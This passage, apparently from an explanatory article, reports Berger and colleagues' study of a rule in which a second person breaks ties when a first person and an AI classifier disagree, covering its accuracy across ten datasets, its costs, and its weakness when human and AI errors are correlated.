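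Berger and colleagues compared this rule with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. In two datasets, dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer, and in another two, expert and less experienced doctors classified growths seen during colonoscopies. In the others, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether videos were deepfakes, whether headlines were true, and whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the rule by pairing answers that people had given without help, so nobody followed it in practice.

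The rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, with gains ranging from 0.3 points for beer reviews to 6.7 for hotel reviews. The average gain was about 4.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3), although the intervals for four individual datasets included zero. Low performers gained the most, about 8 points, compared with 2 for high performers.

### Why the tiebreaker did better

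The difference comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People shown the AI's advice | 34% | 20% |
| Second person breaking the tie | 71% | 53% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer. Tiebreakers had no first answer to defend, and sided with the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that advice fails because people can't tell good advice from bad well enough and accept too little of it. The second reason seems to explain most of the gap, because the two groups were almost equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. These percentages give a d′ of about 0.4 for people shown the advice and 0.5 for tiebreakers.

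The method worked because the AI was usually right. In 100 cases, there would be about 34 disagreements, and the AI would be right in about 21 of them. People shown its advice would answer 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly, while tiebreakers would answer 21 correctly, the same number as always following the AI. On these averages, using a second person is no more accurate than letting the AI decide every disagreement, though this varies between datasets. But the method keeps a person in every final decision, which Berger and colleagues consider important for accountability.

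Where people are much worse than the AI, persuading them to accept its labels works better than a tiebreaker. The hotel reviews came from Lai and Tan's deception experiment, where people working alone were close to chance and the AI was far more accurate. When people saw the AI's labels and its accuracy, they did about 6 points better than the tiebreaker rule. Berger and colleagues also compared the rule with 16 versions of advice with explanations or other information, and the rule did better than 11 of them. But three of those 11 showed participants highlighted words or examples without the AI's label, so the rule used information that participants didn't have.

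### What the method costs

A second person had to judge between 20% and 49% of cases. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to ordinary advice, which needs only one person per case. Berger and colleagues did not test what a second person could achieve if both saw the advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the same rule, compared it with a majority vote among people alone. The rule was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. A hospital that already asks two doctors to read every scan could therefore save work by adopting the rule, while one that uses a single doctor would need a second doctor for some scans.

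How well this works depends heavily on who breaks the tie. Low performers did 17 points better than with advice when a high performer broke the tie, but 1 point worse when another low performer did. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break ties, since they would see only the disputed cases. The method also needs time for two people to reach separate judgements, which a Patriot crew with a minute to decide wouldn't have.

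The rule was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the rule would lose its advantage once the AI's reliability fell below about 53%. The rule also caught more of the positive cases, such as cancers, in all ten datasets, but correctly cleared more of the negative ones in only half.

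Even if the first person and the AI answer separately, the same misleading image can lead both to the same mistake. They will then agree, and nobody will call a tiebreaker. If their errors are independent, a person who is 80% accurate and an AI that is 90% accurate are both wrong in 2% of cases. If the person is also wrong whenever the AI is, they are both wrong in 10% of cases. Even if the tiebreaker is right in 80% of the cases where they disagree, the rule is then only 88% accurate, which is worse than the AI alone. An organisation can estimate this risk by having people judge a sample of cases with known answers and counting how often they share the AI's errors.

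The rule would not have kept accuracy high when the heart-sound classifier began getting every case wrong. If physicians working alone were right 75% of the time, the rule would have given the right answer in 56% of cases, about the same as the physicians who saw the labels. But as disagreements became more common, the hospital would have needed more tiebreakers, which might have alerted it to the failure.
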